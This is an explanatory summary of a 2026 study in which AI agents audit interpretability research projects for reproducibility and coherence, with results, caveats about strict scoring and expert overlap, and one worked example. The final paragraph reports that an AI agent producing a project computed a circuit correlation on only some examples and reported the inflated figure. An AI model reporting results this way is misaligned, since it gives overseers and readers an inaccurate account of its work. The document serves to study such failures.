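Benchmarks compare methods, but they don't show whether a particular paper's results are right. Reviewers rarely have time to run a paper's code, so they mostly judge the write-up. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of AI agents that reads an interpretability project's report, runs its code, tries to reproduce the results, and tests whether the findings hold for new data or another model.

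They tried the system on 30 projects. More than 90% had at least one failure in reproducibility, and 80% had at least one in coherence, such as a conclusion that the evidence did not support. Human experts using the same checklists found 87 failures. The system found 67 of these and another 51 that the experts had missed. It agreed with the experts on more than 80% of the checks, but agreement dropped to about 45% on average for versions that could read only the report or could not run the code.

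AI agents had produced 20 of the 30 projects, so the 90% is not an estimate for published papers. The scoring was also strict, because the system checked each project three times and recorded a failure if any run found one. If a single run wrongly failed a sound item 5% of the time, at least one of three independent runs would do so $1 - 0.95^3 \approx 14\%$ of the time. Many of the failures were minor, such as missing software packages or errors that the next block of code corrected. Only one expert assessed each project, and all three experts co-wrote the study.

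Some failures were more serious. In one project, an AI agent had looked for the circuit that a language model uses to predict acronyms, and reported a correlation of 0.66 between the circuit's outputs and the model's. When Bai and colleagues had their system repeat the work, it got 0.72. The difference prompted them to check the code, and they found that the agent had calculated the correlation on only some of the examples.
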